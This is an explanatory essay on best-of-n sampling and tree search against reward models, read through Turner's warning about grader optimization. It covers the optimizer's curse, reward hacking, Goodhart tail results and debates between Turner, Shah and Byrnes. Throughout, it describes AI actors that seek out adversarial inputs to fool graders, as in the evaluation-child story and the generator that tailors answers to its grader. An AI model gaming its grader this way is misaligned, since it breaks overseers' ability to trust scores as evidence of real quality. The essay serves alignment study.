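# Best-of-n sampling and search against reward models as cases of grader optimization

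## The warning against grader optimization and the basics of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get a better answer out of a language model. The system generates n answers to the same question, a second model or a program scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Tree search similarly uses scores to choose among candidates, but it builds an answer in steps and scores partial answers to decide which to extend. Both methods use extra computing power to improve the answer, and how well they work depends on how good the scores are.

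In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner and his co-author Garrett Baker warned against a way of designing AI systems that looks a lot like best-of-n sampling. (Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.) Turner had future, highly capable agents in mind, not chatbots that pick the best of a few drafts. But the argument is about what happens when a system pursues whatever scores highest, so it is relevant well beyond those agents.

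### Actors and graders

In the design that Turner criticizes, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores each one. The grader can be a neural network, a set of software tests, a formula, a person, or almost anything else that produces a score.

Suppose someone wants an AI that makes an enormous number of diamonds. They build a grader that reads a plan and predicts how many diamonds it will yield, then train an actor to propose plans that the grader rates as highly as possible. On paper, this splits a hard problem into two easier ones: building a good enough grader and training an actor that really wants high grades.

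Turner objects that an actor seeking high grades doesn't care about diamonds. Every predictor makes mistakes, so for some plans the predicted number of diamonds differs from the real number. If one plan yields a million diamonds and scores a million, while another yields none and scores ten million, the actor will prefer the second if it can find it. It gets better at finding such plans as it gets better at planning. Turner calls these plans adversarial inputs, meaning candidates that earn a high score by triggering an error in the grader. The actor doesn't need to be malicious to choose them, because it wants high scores and some of the highest scores are mistakes.

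Making the grader cleverer does not obviously help. A panel of enhanced humans could think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan will produce, but Turner argues that the set of possible plans is so large that it contains some sequence of actions which would impair the panel's thinking and get them to write down a huge number. A grader that simulates the world and counts the diamonds a hundred years from now would give top marks to a plan that accumulates diamonds only for that date, and to any plan whose diamond count the simulation overestimates. Turner thinks a powerful enough actor would also exploit graders for easier goals, such as petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses, which suggests that the trouble comes from the design rather than the difficulty of defining diamonds.

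Turner calls this pattern grader optimization, and a later edit to the essay narrowed the term to optimization in which the grader's output is the main or only quantity the actor optimizes. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan they would rate as most fun is a grader optimizer, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not. The argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to do, so it is not an objection to using grades during training. It applies even if the actor never tampers with the grader, because a grader that works exactly as it was built can still score a bad plan too high.

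### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrates the point with a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She can magically change what he cares about in one of two ways. The first produces "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and the second produces "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first, the two boys behave alike. Evaluation-child picks the plan that his mental model of his mother rates highest, which usually involves homework. As he gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly too much credit to any plan that keeps him near the gym, so he works a little less and spends a little more time there. If he became far smarter, he would work out her whole evaluation procedure and discover that some meaningless scrawl on a blackboard, with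 his head tilted at the right angle, would get a rating of ten million, while a good day gets eight or nine. Value-child never looks for the scrawl because it involves no hard work, which makes it a bad plan to him.

The story assumes that a mind like value-child is possible, which some readers doubted. Turner responded with a second essay describing in detail how such a child might get through a morning at school without ever aiming at a high rating, an account he labels speculative. Turner also conceded that other people can deliberately fool value-child, and claimed only the advantage that value-child does not try to fool himself.

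### Turner's diagnosis

The statistics behind the story come from decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) examines what happens when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will tend to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen.

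Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let B be the option with the highest true value and W the option with the highest estimate. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is at most B's, so W's estimate overshoots its true value by at least as much as B's does. Which option is B does not depend on the estimates, so B's overshoot averages zero. W's overshoot must therefore average zero or more.

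The notes reproduce the original figures for the size of this effect when all the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate grows as options are added, but at a slowing rate.

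The overshoot is largest when the options are equally good. When they differ, the best one often wins on merit. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected a simulation error in their results for three options of unequal value. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the average overshoot is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the overshoot falls to 0.07. It therefore shrinks as the options spread out, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Shared errors also reduce it. If every plan for an oil field rests on the same wrong guess about how much oil is there, the error doesn't make one plan look better than another.

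Smith and Winkler proposed correcting for the optimizer's curse by using Bayes' rule to pull high estimates towards what one would have expected beforehand. This removes the curse if the prior expectations and error sizes are right, but Ben-Haim questions where anyone would get those. Turner raises the same objection for a case with higher stakes, arguing that a search over a vast space of plans would also find the flaws in the prior.

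Turner's argument also goes beyond the statistics. In the decision-analysis setting, the options are fixed and errors in their favor arise by chance, whereas an actor that cares only about the score produces options because the grader will overrate them. Turner accepts that the curse comes in degrees. A person who picks among three research directions while in a bad mood about one of them may choose slightly wrong, but this does little harm. The curse becomes serious when the search is wide and aims at the score.

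This is why Turner objects to the argmax over all plans. The argmax of a function is the input that gives it its highest value, and much theoretical work on rational agents models them as taking the argmax of expected value over everything they could do. Turner argues that a search through every possible plan is bound to find the ones that fool the evaluation most. Even if checking one more plan takes no effort and the agent can discard it if it looks worse, the plan might only appear to beat the current best.

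One reader replied that this argument is too broad. A grader could give a score of one to a single harmless plan, written out in full, and zero to everything else, and the argmax would then be safe. Turner agreed and restricted the claim to cases where the designers want a plan they could not have specified themselves. The concession is fair but gives up little, since people who can write out the plan do not need a search.

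Turner also appeals to the non-adversarial principle, a proposed design rule for advanced AI. It holds that designers should never run a computation that is trying to defeat them, even if they expect to win. To keep an AI off the internet, for example, they should first build one that doesn't look for a way online, and treat cutting the cable as a backup, like the containment shell around a reactor. The actor and grader design breaks this rule from the start because the actor works to trick the grader.

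Turner argues that judging a plan stops being easier than coming up with one once the actor knows how the grader works and writes plans to suit it. If so, the design can't be defended on the grounds that the grader's easier task should let it stay ahead. Turner put about 95% on the prediction that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% even for a grader reasonably smarter than the actor. These figures are personal judgements with no measurements behind them.

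### Best-of-n sampling, step by step

A language model writes by choosing one fragment of text after another, partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The model that produces these answers is called the base policy, or generator. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from it, has a grader score each one, and returns the answer with the highest score, all without changing the model.

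Lambert (2025) works through a grid of scores in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The four answers to one question in the grid score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The table below lists those scores in a different order, next to four invented answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest?" The last column, also invented, shows how good each answer really is.

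| Draw | Answer | Grader's score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "100 °C, the same as anywhere" | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is lower" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | "Lower than at sea level" | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Three confident, well-organized paragraphs that arrive at 85 °C | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The system returns the correct answer with n = 2 or n = 3, but the confident wrong one with n = 4. The fourth draw, which corresponds to the free extra plan in Turner's argument, made the result worse.

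The grader's score is the proxy reward, and the answer's real quality is the true reward. When the number of draws goes from three to four, the returned answer's proxy reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while its true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1. When this happens on average over many questions, it is called overoptimization. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which uses it for the point at which further optimization against a learned score starts to lower the true reward. Many papers call it reward hacking.

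Overoptimization is a stronger claim than the optimizer's curse. If three options are equally good, the estimate for the one that scores highest will be too high, but choosing it does no harm. A system can be subject to the curse at every n and still return better answers as n grows. Establishing overoptimization therefore requires showing that true reward falls, not just that there is a gap between proxy reward and true reward.

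In most work on best-of-n, the grader is a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. To train one, engineers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person picks, and adjust the network until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual assumption that the chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference d between the two scores, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the scores in the table were on that scale, the gap of 0.2 between the wrong essay and the right answer would correspond to a prediction that about 55 people in 100 prefer the essay. Best-of-n returns the essay every time, however small the gap.

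A reward model can realistically fail by giving a long wrong answer a high score. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and stylistically overdone answers among those that score well but that people judge poorly. Lambert calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective". The true reward is also hard to define. OpenAI points out in an explanation of the mathematics of best-of-n that even human preferences can fail to capture what matters.

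Some questions can be graded more strictly by a verifier, which judges whether an answer is correct. A verifier may be a trained model or a program, such as one that compares a number with a stored solution or runs code against tests. A program that checked the stated boiling point against the correct value would have rejected the 85 °C essay. Such verifiers work mostly in mathematics and programming, and Liu and colleagues note that they usually capture only a narrow part of what makes an answer good. A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of an answer as well as the whole, so it is well suited to tree search.

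To compare how strongly different methods optimize, researchers also measure how far selection has moved the system's output from what the base policy would have produced. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and express it in units called nats.

### Where the method is in use

WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, was an early success for best-of-n sampling. OpenAI reports that choosing the best of 64 answers beat a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Even choosing the best of four significantly raised human ratings.

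According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), n still typically lies between 4 and 64, and at 64 the win rate is 10–20% better than when the model takes the most probable word at every step. Lambert writes that related techniques are often behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computing on each question, though the book cites no company's documentation for this. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic's early 2025 account of experiments that sampled several independent lines of thought and picked one by majority vote, by asking a second copy of the model to check the work, or with a learned scoring function. The Scaling Intelligence Lab at Stanford describes a coding system that combines graders. The model writes ten candidate fixes for a software bug along with its own tests, the tests narrow the ten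 to three, and a separate selection stage picks the winner.

Developers also use the method to produce training data. They generate several answers to each of many prompts, keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the model on those. This is usually called rejection sampling, although some authors use that name for plain best-of-n too. In one well-documented case, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used rejection sampling alone for the early rounds of training on human preferences and later added reinforcement learning on top. Meta sampled only from the largest, 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in this kind of training, so outsiders mostly cannot tell how selective current developers are or how good their graders are. These details matter more here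 than when a user asks a single question, because a grader's mistake in the training data teaches the model to repeat it instead of spoiling only one answer.

Best-of-n sampling takes an explicit argmax over a grader's scores, which is the operation Turner warned about. People dispute whether the method counts as grader optimization because this version is mild: the argmax runs over a few dozen answers rather than every possible plan, and the base policy ordinarily writes those answers without aiming at the grader. But anyone can increase n without changing the generator or the grader, so what happens to true reward as n grows should bear on the warning. If true reward eventually falls even with good graders, existing systems support Turner's worry, but if it falls only with poor graders, the fault may lie with the graders rather than the design.

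## Whether choosing the highest-scored sample is grader optimization

Turner's wording supports different verdicts on whether best-of-n sampling is grader optimization, depending on which part of the system is considered. The system resembles the design Turner warned against, since it has a grader and takes an argmax over the grader's scores. But Turner's definition concerns what an agent is trying to do, and it is hard to say which part of the system is the agent. The language model generates the answers without any contact with the grader, and the selection step only picks the one with the highest score.

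### The argument that it is not

Whether an agent counts as a grader-optimizer depends on why it plans, which Turner illustrates with two men called Bill. One Bill finds that his diamonds have been stolen, and has to decide which leads to think about, and for how long, before he acts. The other has only ever wanted to believe that he owns diamonds, and he studies psychology and neuroscience to get better at deceiving himself. Both evaluate plans, but only the self-deceiver is a grader-optimizer, because for the robbed Bill a highly rated plan is a by-product of trying to get the diamonds back.

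On this reading, best-of-n falls outside the definition:

1. Grader optimization requires an actor whose main or only aim is a high score from the grader.
2. In a best-of-n system, the actor is the base policy, because nothing else comes up with answers.
3. The base policy would write the same answers, with the same probabilities, if the grader did not exist.
4. So the actor does not aim at the score, and the system is not a grader-optimizer.

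In plain best-of-n, the base policy does ignore the grader. Turner's account of human planning also supports the view that best-of-n is not grader optimization. In a comment on the first essay, Wei Dai asked whether a person who rules out part of the plan space is still taking an argmax over the rest. Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans, and that the result depends mostly on the habits of thought that produce them. Best-of-4 is similar, since the result depends mostly on the base policy, which writes the four drafts, and the grader only chooses among them.

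The argument that choosing the highest-scored sample isn't grader optimization is weak because it assumes that only the model generating the answers can optimize for the score. A system that generates samples and selects among them can favor high scores even if the model doesn't.

### The argument that it is

Turner made the key remark for this side in a later comment. A reader had guessed that a grader-optimizer is anything that approximates an argmax. Turner rephrased this as something that tries to optimize a grader's outputs as its final end, either "de facto, via argmax" or because it wants the number to be high. The words "de facto" seem to let in systems that want nothing at all. The argument then runs:

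1. A system is a grader-optimizer if it optimizes the grader's output as its end, whether or not any part of it has that as a motive.
2. A best-of-n system compares its candidates by score and by nothing else.
3. A candidate's truth or usefulness can therefore help it only by raising its score.
4. So the system as a whole optimizes the grader's output over the n candidates.

Another of Turner's replies suggests a rough test. A commenter asked whether a person who searches widely enough eventually becomes a grader-optimizer. Turner said no, because such a person would not strongly want to be handed the plan they would rate highest of all, except perhaps out of curiosity. By contrast, the selection step in best-of-n would always return the highest-scoring possible text if it were among the candidates, even if that text were gibberish.

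A person who saw gibberish score so well would wonder why. One participant in these discussions noticed that an argmax planner predicts what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but not what would happen if it chose plans by taking the highest-scored one. An agent that considered the second question would foresee that this method turns up plans that fool the grader. Best-of-n has no step for considering that question, but the engineers who set n can, and they use the score only as a tool for getting good answers.

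The argument for inclusion is also incomplete. The selection step optimizes only the score, but the output also depends on which answers the base policy samples. If the base policy writes some answer with probability p, best-of-n cannot return that answer with probability greater than n × p, because the answer has to appear among the draws. With four draws, for example, no answer becomes more than four times as likely. This suggests that the selection rule fits Turner's "de facto" wording exactly, while the system as a whole fits it more closely as n grows.

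### From four draws to unlimited draws and trees

Best-of-4 falls under Turner's exception for cases with few options, such as the three research directions. Turner also makes an exception for agents with few possible actions, where Turner expects the problem of adversarial inputs to be "pretty tame", but this doesn't apply to written answers because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, there are 10^1500 possible texts that are 300 fragments long. Turner says that once an agent's actions include three-paragraph descriptions in English, some of them will be seriously adversarial, and a smart agent in search of approval will find them. Best-of-4 is mild because it compares only four texts, and because the model that wrote them was not searching for the grader's mistakes.

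The conclusion changes if n has no limit. A language model gives practically every text some chance of appearing, unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens or rounds their probabilities to zero. As n grows, the candidates therefore come to include every possible answer, and best-of-n becomes an argmax over all of them, which is the procedure Turner rejects. The base policy still doesn't use the score to generate texts, but this no longer offers protection, because the policy now only supplies the list of all texts.

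There is no particular n at which a best-of-n system becomes a grader-optimizer. In an example from a discussion of reward models, the system samples from a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. If every sentence is equally likely, best-of-64 returns the adversarial one about once in 16,000 attempts. With a million draws, the system returns it 63% of the time, and with ten million, almost always.

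With similar effort, tree search fits the definition better than best-of-n does. Suppose the base policy proposes five continuations at each of ten steps, and the grader picks one each time. The grader scores only 50 pieces of text, but its choices select one path out of 5^10, or nearly ten million. This greedy search won't usually find the best path. But each new step continues text the grader has already chosen, so the score influences what the base policy writes, whereas in best-of-n the base policy would have written the same samples without the grader. Turner's worry about long plans also applies here, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

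### Filtering, training and a generator that knows its grader

So far the generator has stayed the same while the search got harder. Developers can also train the generator to get high scores from the grader, which works differently from filtering its output.

A commenter in an online discussion of training on human feedback argued that filtering a model's answers by score differs from training the model on those scores. People who rate answers make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". In the text that language models learn from, sounding well reasoned and being well reasoned tend to go together. They still go together in what the model already writes, so filtering for answers that sound impressive also selects for some real quality. Training changes the model by strengthening whatever causes high scores. If the model has separate mechanisms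 for sounding right and being right, training can strengthen the first without strengthening the second.

Eric Neyman, Drake Thomas and another commenter turned this into a toy model with three parts. Part A aims at both truth and persuasion, part B only at truth, and part C only at persuasion. The parts contribute random amounts a, b and c, each drawn from a bell curve, with weights α, β and γ that add up to one. The output's truth is T = αa + βb, and its persuasiveness, the only quantity the grader measures, is P = αa + γc.

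Filtering doesn't change the weights. If σ_A and σ_C are the spreads of a and c, each extra point of persuasiveness comes with an average of α²σ_A² / (α²σ_A² + γ²σ_C²) extra points of truth, which is positive as long as part A has some weight. Training changes the weights, and P is highest when all the weight is on A or C, whichever has the higher average. If C has the higher average, putting all the weight there reduces truth to zero.

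An invented example shows how much the two methods' results can differ. The weights are one third each, the spreads are all 1, a and b average 1, and c averages 2.

| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the original model | 1 | 0.67 |
| Best of about 36 draws | 2 | 1.17 |
| Training the weights | 2 | 0 |

The commenter who posted the model had little confidence in it beyond this illustration. Filtering never does harm in the model, but best-of-n does show overoptimization in practice. Strong enough selection can also break the link between score and quality, because the pattern that holds for ordinary answers may not hold for the most extreme ones. Filtering needs many draws to reach that point. Another participant noted that selection as strong as 30 nats would take around 10^13 draws, which nobody will pay for, while training can move a model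 that far.

Other participants doubted that training is worse in principle. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from the base policy. If r is an answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of such training gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This only reweights what the base policy would have written, much as filtering does, so it has no special tendency to break correlations. Real training may not approach this ideal, since training scores only a small sample of answers. The ideal also handles extreme errors badly. In the example with a million sentences, any λ small enough to make a score of 99 much more likely than a score of 50 would give nearly all the probability to the adversarial sentence.

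Training a generator on a grader does not by definition make it a grader-optimizer. Turner argues that rewards in training shape an agent without necessarily becoming what it cares about. He suggested that a mother could raise a child to value hard work for its own sake by giving M&Ms and praise at the right moments and explaining what they were for. A generator trained on a grader might likewise learn to write good answers. But it might also learn the grader's weaknesses, and best-of-n with the same grader would then select from drafts already skewed towards answers it wrongly scores highly. Meta combined filtering with training when it used rejection sampling for Llama 2.

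The remaining case is a generator that knows how the grader works. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* examines when a main system will exploit flaws in a helper model it relies on. This depends partly on how much computation the main system can spend on finding an exploit and how much it knows about the helper. An exploit is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, so knowledge alone doesn't make a generator a grader-optimizer. A generator that also tailors its answers to the grader is in the same position as evaluation-child, and it fits Turner's definition even when it produces only one answer.

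Selection can make occasional gaming of the grader much more common among the returned answers. Suppose a generator games the grader in one draft out of 50, and such a draft always gets the top score. Best-of-4 would then return a gamed answer about 8% of the time, and best-of-64 about 73%.

### Objections from Shah and Byrnes

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that the warning matters for systems that search a large space of plans and carry out the highest-scoring one. But he did not think this was a reason to avoid the design, because the alternatives might be no better.

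One of Shah's objections is to the idea that realistic agents are safer because they consider only two or three plans. He doesn't think a short list makes an agent safer unless one knows how the plans got onto it. If they resemble plans people have tried before, that helps for a while, but eventually people will want new ones. If they come from a safe subset, someone has to explain what the subset is and why the agent stays inside it. If they come from good values, those values might be slightly wrong. And if the plans weren't strongly selected, the agent probably isn't very capable.

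This objection is useful for judging best-of-n because it focuses on the generator rather than n. In the plain case, Shah's question has a decent answer. The candidates come from a model that learned to imitate text and was never trained on this grader, so they should mostly resemble things people have already written. This answer is weaker once developers have trained the generator on the same grader, and best-of-4 may then be stronger optimization than its small n suggests.

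Shah's other objection is that instilling values has a parallel problem. Instead of value-child, the mother might get "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Turner replied that Shah was asking how to instill the right values but not how to build the right grader and train the actor to obey it. Even if both projects succeeded, Turner argued, an actor that cares about a diamond-loving grader's scores wouldn't make diamonds, whereas an agent that cares about diamonds would.

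Turner added that values can survive some damage. For example, someone whose decisions became erratic whenever they saw one particular QR code would probably still live much the same life. Shah answered that he meant a different kind of damage, in which a trainer might accidentally reward an agent for making pictures of diamonds, or for wanting pretty, transparent rocks. That agent might one day fill the universe with clear quartz.

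Another participant sided with Turner, arguing that both designs require specifying the goal, but grader optimization also produces an actor that wants to fool the grader even when everything has gone to plan. Shah replied that if everything had gone to plan, the grader would be perfect and the actor couldn't fool it. He thought it unclear which design was better. That seems right based on this exchange, since neither side offered a way to measure whether slightly wrong values do more harm than a slightly wrong grader. The designs are also harder to compare in language models, because developers often use a reward model to train the generator, and the reward model's mistakes can then get into the answers with or without best-of-n.

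Shah also argued that a good grader would see more than the finished plan. The purpose of making a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond is hard to tell from the plan alone, but the reasoning behind the plan might reveal it. The usual grader in best-of-n gets only the question and the finished answer, so it is easier to fool.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner's real target was simple graders that nobody updates. Such graders can't account for how sketchy a plan seems, for example, and they face an enormous space of possibilities. Byrnes also thought that Turner's preferred design only hides the conflict without resolving it. If a programmer and an AI have slightly different ideas of what a diamond is, what the AI sees as a clever way of making diamonds will look to the programmer like an exploit. After further discussion, Turner attributed the disagreement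 to unclear writing and pointed to the narrowed definition.

Byrnes's description fits the grader in best-of-n well, since it is usually a fixed network that turns one answer into one number and isn't updated on the answers it rejects. But a few dozen draws fall far short of his condition that the search cover an enormous space of possibilities.

### Three claims in the warning

Turner's warning contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence, whatever we call best-of-n. The most modest is that selection favors samples the grader overrates. This is the optimizer's curse, and it applies to best-of-4 as well as to a superintelligent planner. It doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and neither Shah nor Byrnes disputes it.

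A stronger claim is that harder search eventually lowers true quality. This requires bad answers with inflated scores to displace good ones at the top of the ranking, and the grader's errors may be too small or too rare for that at any practical n. The decline can also come so late that someone who stopped at 64 draws would see only improvement. In the example of the million sentences, if the ordinary sentences are exactly as good as their scores and the adversarial one is worthless, the average quality of the returned sentence rises from 50 with one draw to 99.8 with about 1,000, then falls to 37 with a million.

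The most contested claim is that a better grader does not solve the problem. Turner grants that a perfect grader would work in theory, but advises against trying to fix the design with more graders or smarter ones. When a commenter suggested looking for plans that many differently trained graders all rate well, Turner replied that the actor would still be trying to trick each of them. Shah thinks a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the actor can't exploit its remaining errors.

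Turner's estimates of 95% and 90% that graders will stay insecure are relevant to this last dispute. In both, he assumes an opponent that uses its intelligence to look for errors. A base policy that has never interacted with the grader is a much weaker opponent, so a grader could be good enough for best-of-n and still fail against the agents Turner has in mind.

It also matters whether a better grader would prevent the fall in quality or only delay it. If a better grader made the adversarial sentence a hundred times rarer, quality would peak at about 10,000 draws instead of 1,000 and then still fall.

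## What the mathematics predicts as selection gets harder

Best-of-n is simple enough that researchers can calculate how it affects answer quality, given assumptions about the grader's errors. Under some assumptions, quality keeps improving as n grows, and under others it rises and then falls.

### How far selection can move the output

Most papers measure the strength of best-of-n by its KL divergence from the base policy, which they calculate as log n − (n−1)/n, using the natural logarithm. The formula comes from how much selection changes each answer's probability. If a single draw has probability u of scoring below a given answer, the other n − 1 draws all score below it with probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one selected, so selection makes the answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives the formula.

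| Draws | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, and OpenAI considers this slow growth the method's main limitation. In its work on summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

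Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose the base policy answers yes or no with equal probability and the grader scores "yes" higher. No matter how many draws it takes, the system can at most answer "yes" every time, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. But the formula gives 5.9 nats at 1,000 draws and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when the base policy hardly ever writes the same answer twice in n draws. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For best-of-64 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats, so the formula is much more accurate for essays than for multiple-choice questions.

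The probability that best-of-n returns one particular bad answer matters more for Turner's warning. Beirami and colleagues derive this probability exactly, assuming that no two answers have the same score. Let F be the chance that one draw scores no higher than a given answer, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than the answer with probability F^n, and all score strictly lower with probability G^n, so best-of-n returns the answer with probability F^n − G^n. The difference F − G is p, the probability that the base policy writes the answer in a single draw. Because F and G are between 0 and 1, F^n − G^n is at most n × (F − G), which agrees with the n × p limit that follows from counting draws.

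For the answer with the top score, F is 1 and the exact probability is 1 − (1−p)^n, which stays close to n × p as long as n × p is small. Selection therefore raises the probability of returning a top-scoring exploit almost as fast as the bound allows. But selection still rarely returns an exploit that the generator almost never writes, like the one-in-a-million adversarial sentence that best-of-64 returned about once in 16,000 attempts.

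The bound also holds for all exploits together if p is their total probability, which is the relevant figure when a grader has thousands of separate flaws. The bound is weak for a common fault, such as confident padding that appears in a quarter of all drafts. It covers only one round of selection, so a tree search that selects at every step can exceed it.

KL divergence doesn't capture this protection, so a trained model and a best-of-n system can have the same divergence from the base policy but carry very different risks. If the base policy writes an exploit once in a million samples, a model that writes it a quarter of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base policy has a divergence of about 2.9 nats. Best-of-64 can diverge by up to 3.2 nats, yet it returns the same exploit at most 0.0064% of the time.

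### Errors that leave the gains intact

Many grading errors are ordinary noise. In the simplest model, an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in proxy reward is an increase in true quality, at any n.

More generally, the fraction of the proxy gain that reflects true quality is σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²), where σ_V is the spread of true quality and σ_X the spread of the grader's errors. If the errors have twice the spread of true quality, a fifth of each proxy gain is still real. With equal spreads, best-of-4 raises true quality by 0.73 standard deviations on average, best-of-100 by 1.77, and best-of-1,000 by 2.29.

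In this model, the optimizer's curse applies however hard the selection, but quality never falls as selection gets harder. The model supports Turner's modest claim that selection favors answers the grader overrates. It also shows that harder selection with an imperfect grader is not necessarily harmful.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain the reason in the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Bell curves thin out so fast that fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. Extreme quality and extreme luck are both so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a moderate amount of each.

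### Errors with heavy tails

Some quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values far more often than they would under a bell curve. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When errors have a heavy tail, the most likely way to get a very high score is through one enormous error.

Thomas and Kwa worked out the consequences in a technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, and then in a paper. The paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), considers a system that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, and then raises the threshold. This is close to best-of-n, because the winner of n draws usually comes from around the top 1/n of scores. The theorem assumes that:

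- error and true quality are independent;
- true quality has a finite average;
- the errors are subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than having a heavy tail;
- very high quality is much rarer than very large errors. As the threshold t rises, the chance that quality exceeds t, even multiplied by some power of t greater than one, must become negligible next to the chance that the error does.

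Under these conditions, the average true quality of the surviving answers returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, so the gains from selection disappear in the limit.

For example, suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. Keeping the top tenth of answers by score raises average quality by about 1.3 standard deviations, but keeping the top thousandth raises it by only 0.3, and the top millionth by 0.03. An error large enough to lift an average answer to a score of 10 occurs once in a thousand answers, whereas true quality of 10 occurs about once in 10^23, so a score that high gives almost no information about quality.

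A reader of the essay objected to the word "catastrophic", since ending up where one started isn't very bad. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while learning another, and that independent errors can't push quality below its starting point. The result therefore supports Turner's claim that harder search eventually lowers true quality, but only from its peak back to the base policy's level. Only a different kind of error could produce a policy that does active damage.

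Making all of a grader's heavy-tailed errors a tenth as large leaves the tail heavy, so the gains still vanish in the limit. In the invented case, though, errors of any given large size become a thousand times rarer, so it takes roughly a thousand times as many draws to do the same harm.

Light-tailed errors give the opposite result. Kwa and colleagues assume that, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t, which is true of bell curves. Under this assumption, harder selection raises average quality without bound if the errors are independent of quality, and quality has a finite average and no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, and that a long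 tail can make optimizing the measure counterproductive.

### What reward models' errors look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the other, smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

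Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so the researchers also ran an attack that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, against an average of about 0.33 for the chat model's own output. The chat model would write that text about once in 10^582 attempts, so best-of-n has practically no chance of finding it.

These tests are evidence for light tails, at least over the range that best-of-64 normally reaches, but they aren't conclusive. The attack tried only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

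If a reward model's errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, more selection should always help. But Gao and colleagues found that true reward eventually falls when a system optimizes against learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones.

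Independence is the weakest assumption in this work. As one critic of the essay noted, graders tend to be accurate for the kinds of cases people had in mind and unreliable elsewhere. An expert who can usually judge a research proposal may not be able to judge one filled with superhumanly clever manipulation. The error in that case depends on the proposal's contents, so it doesn't behave like random noise.

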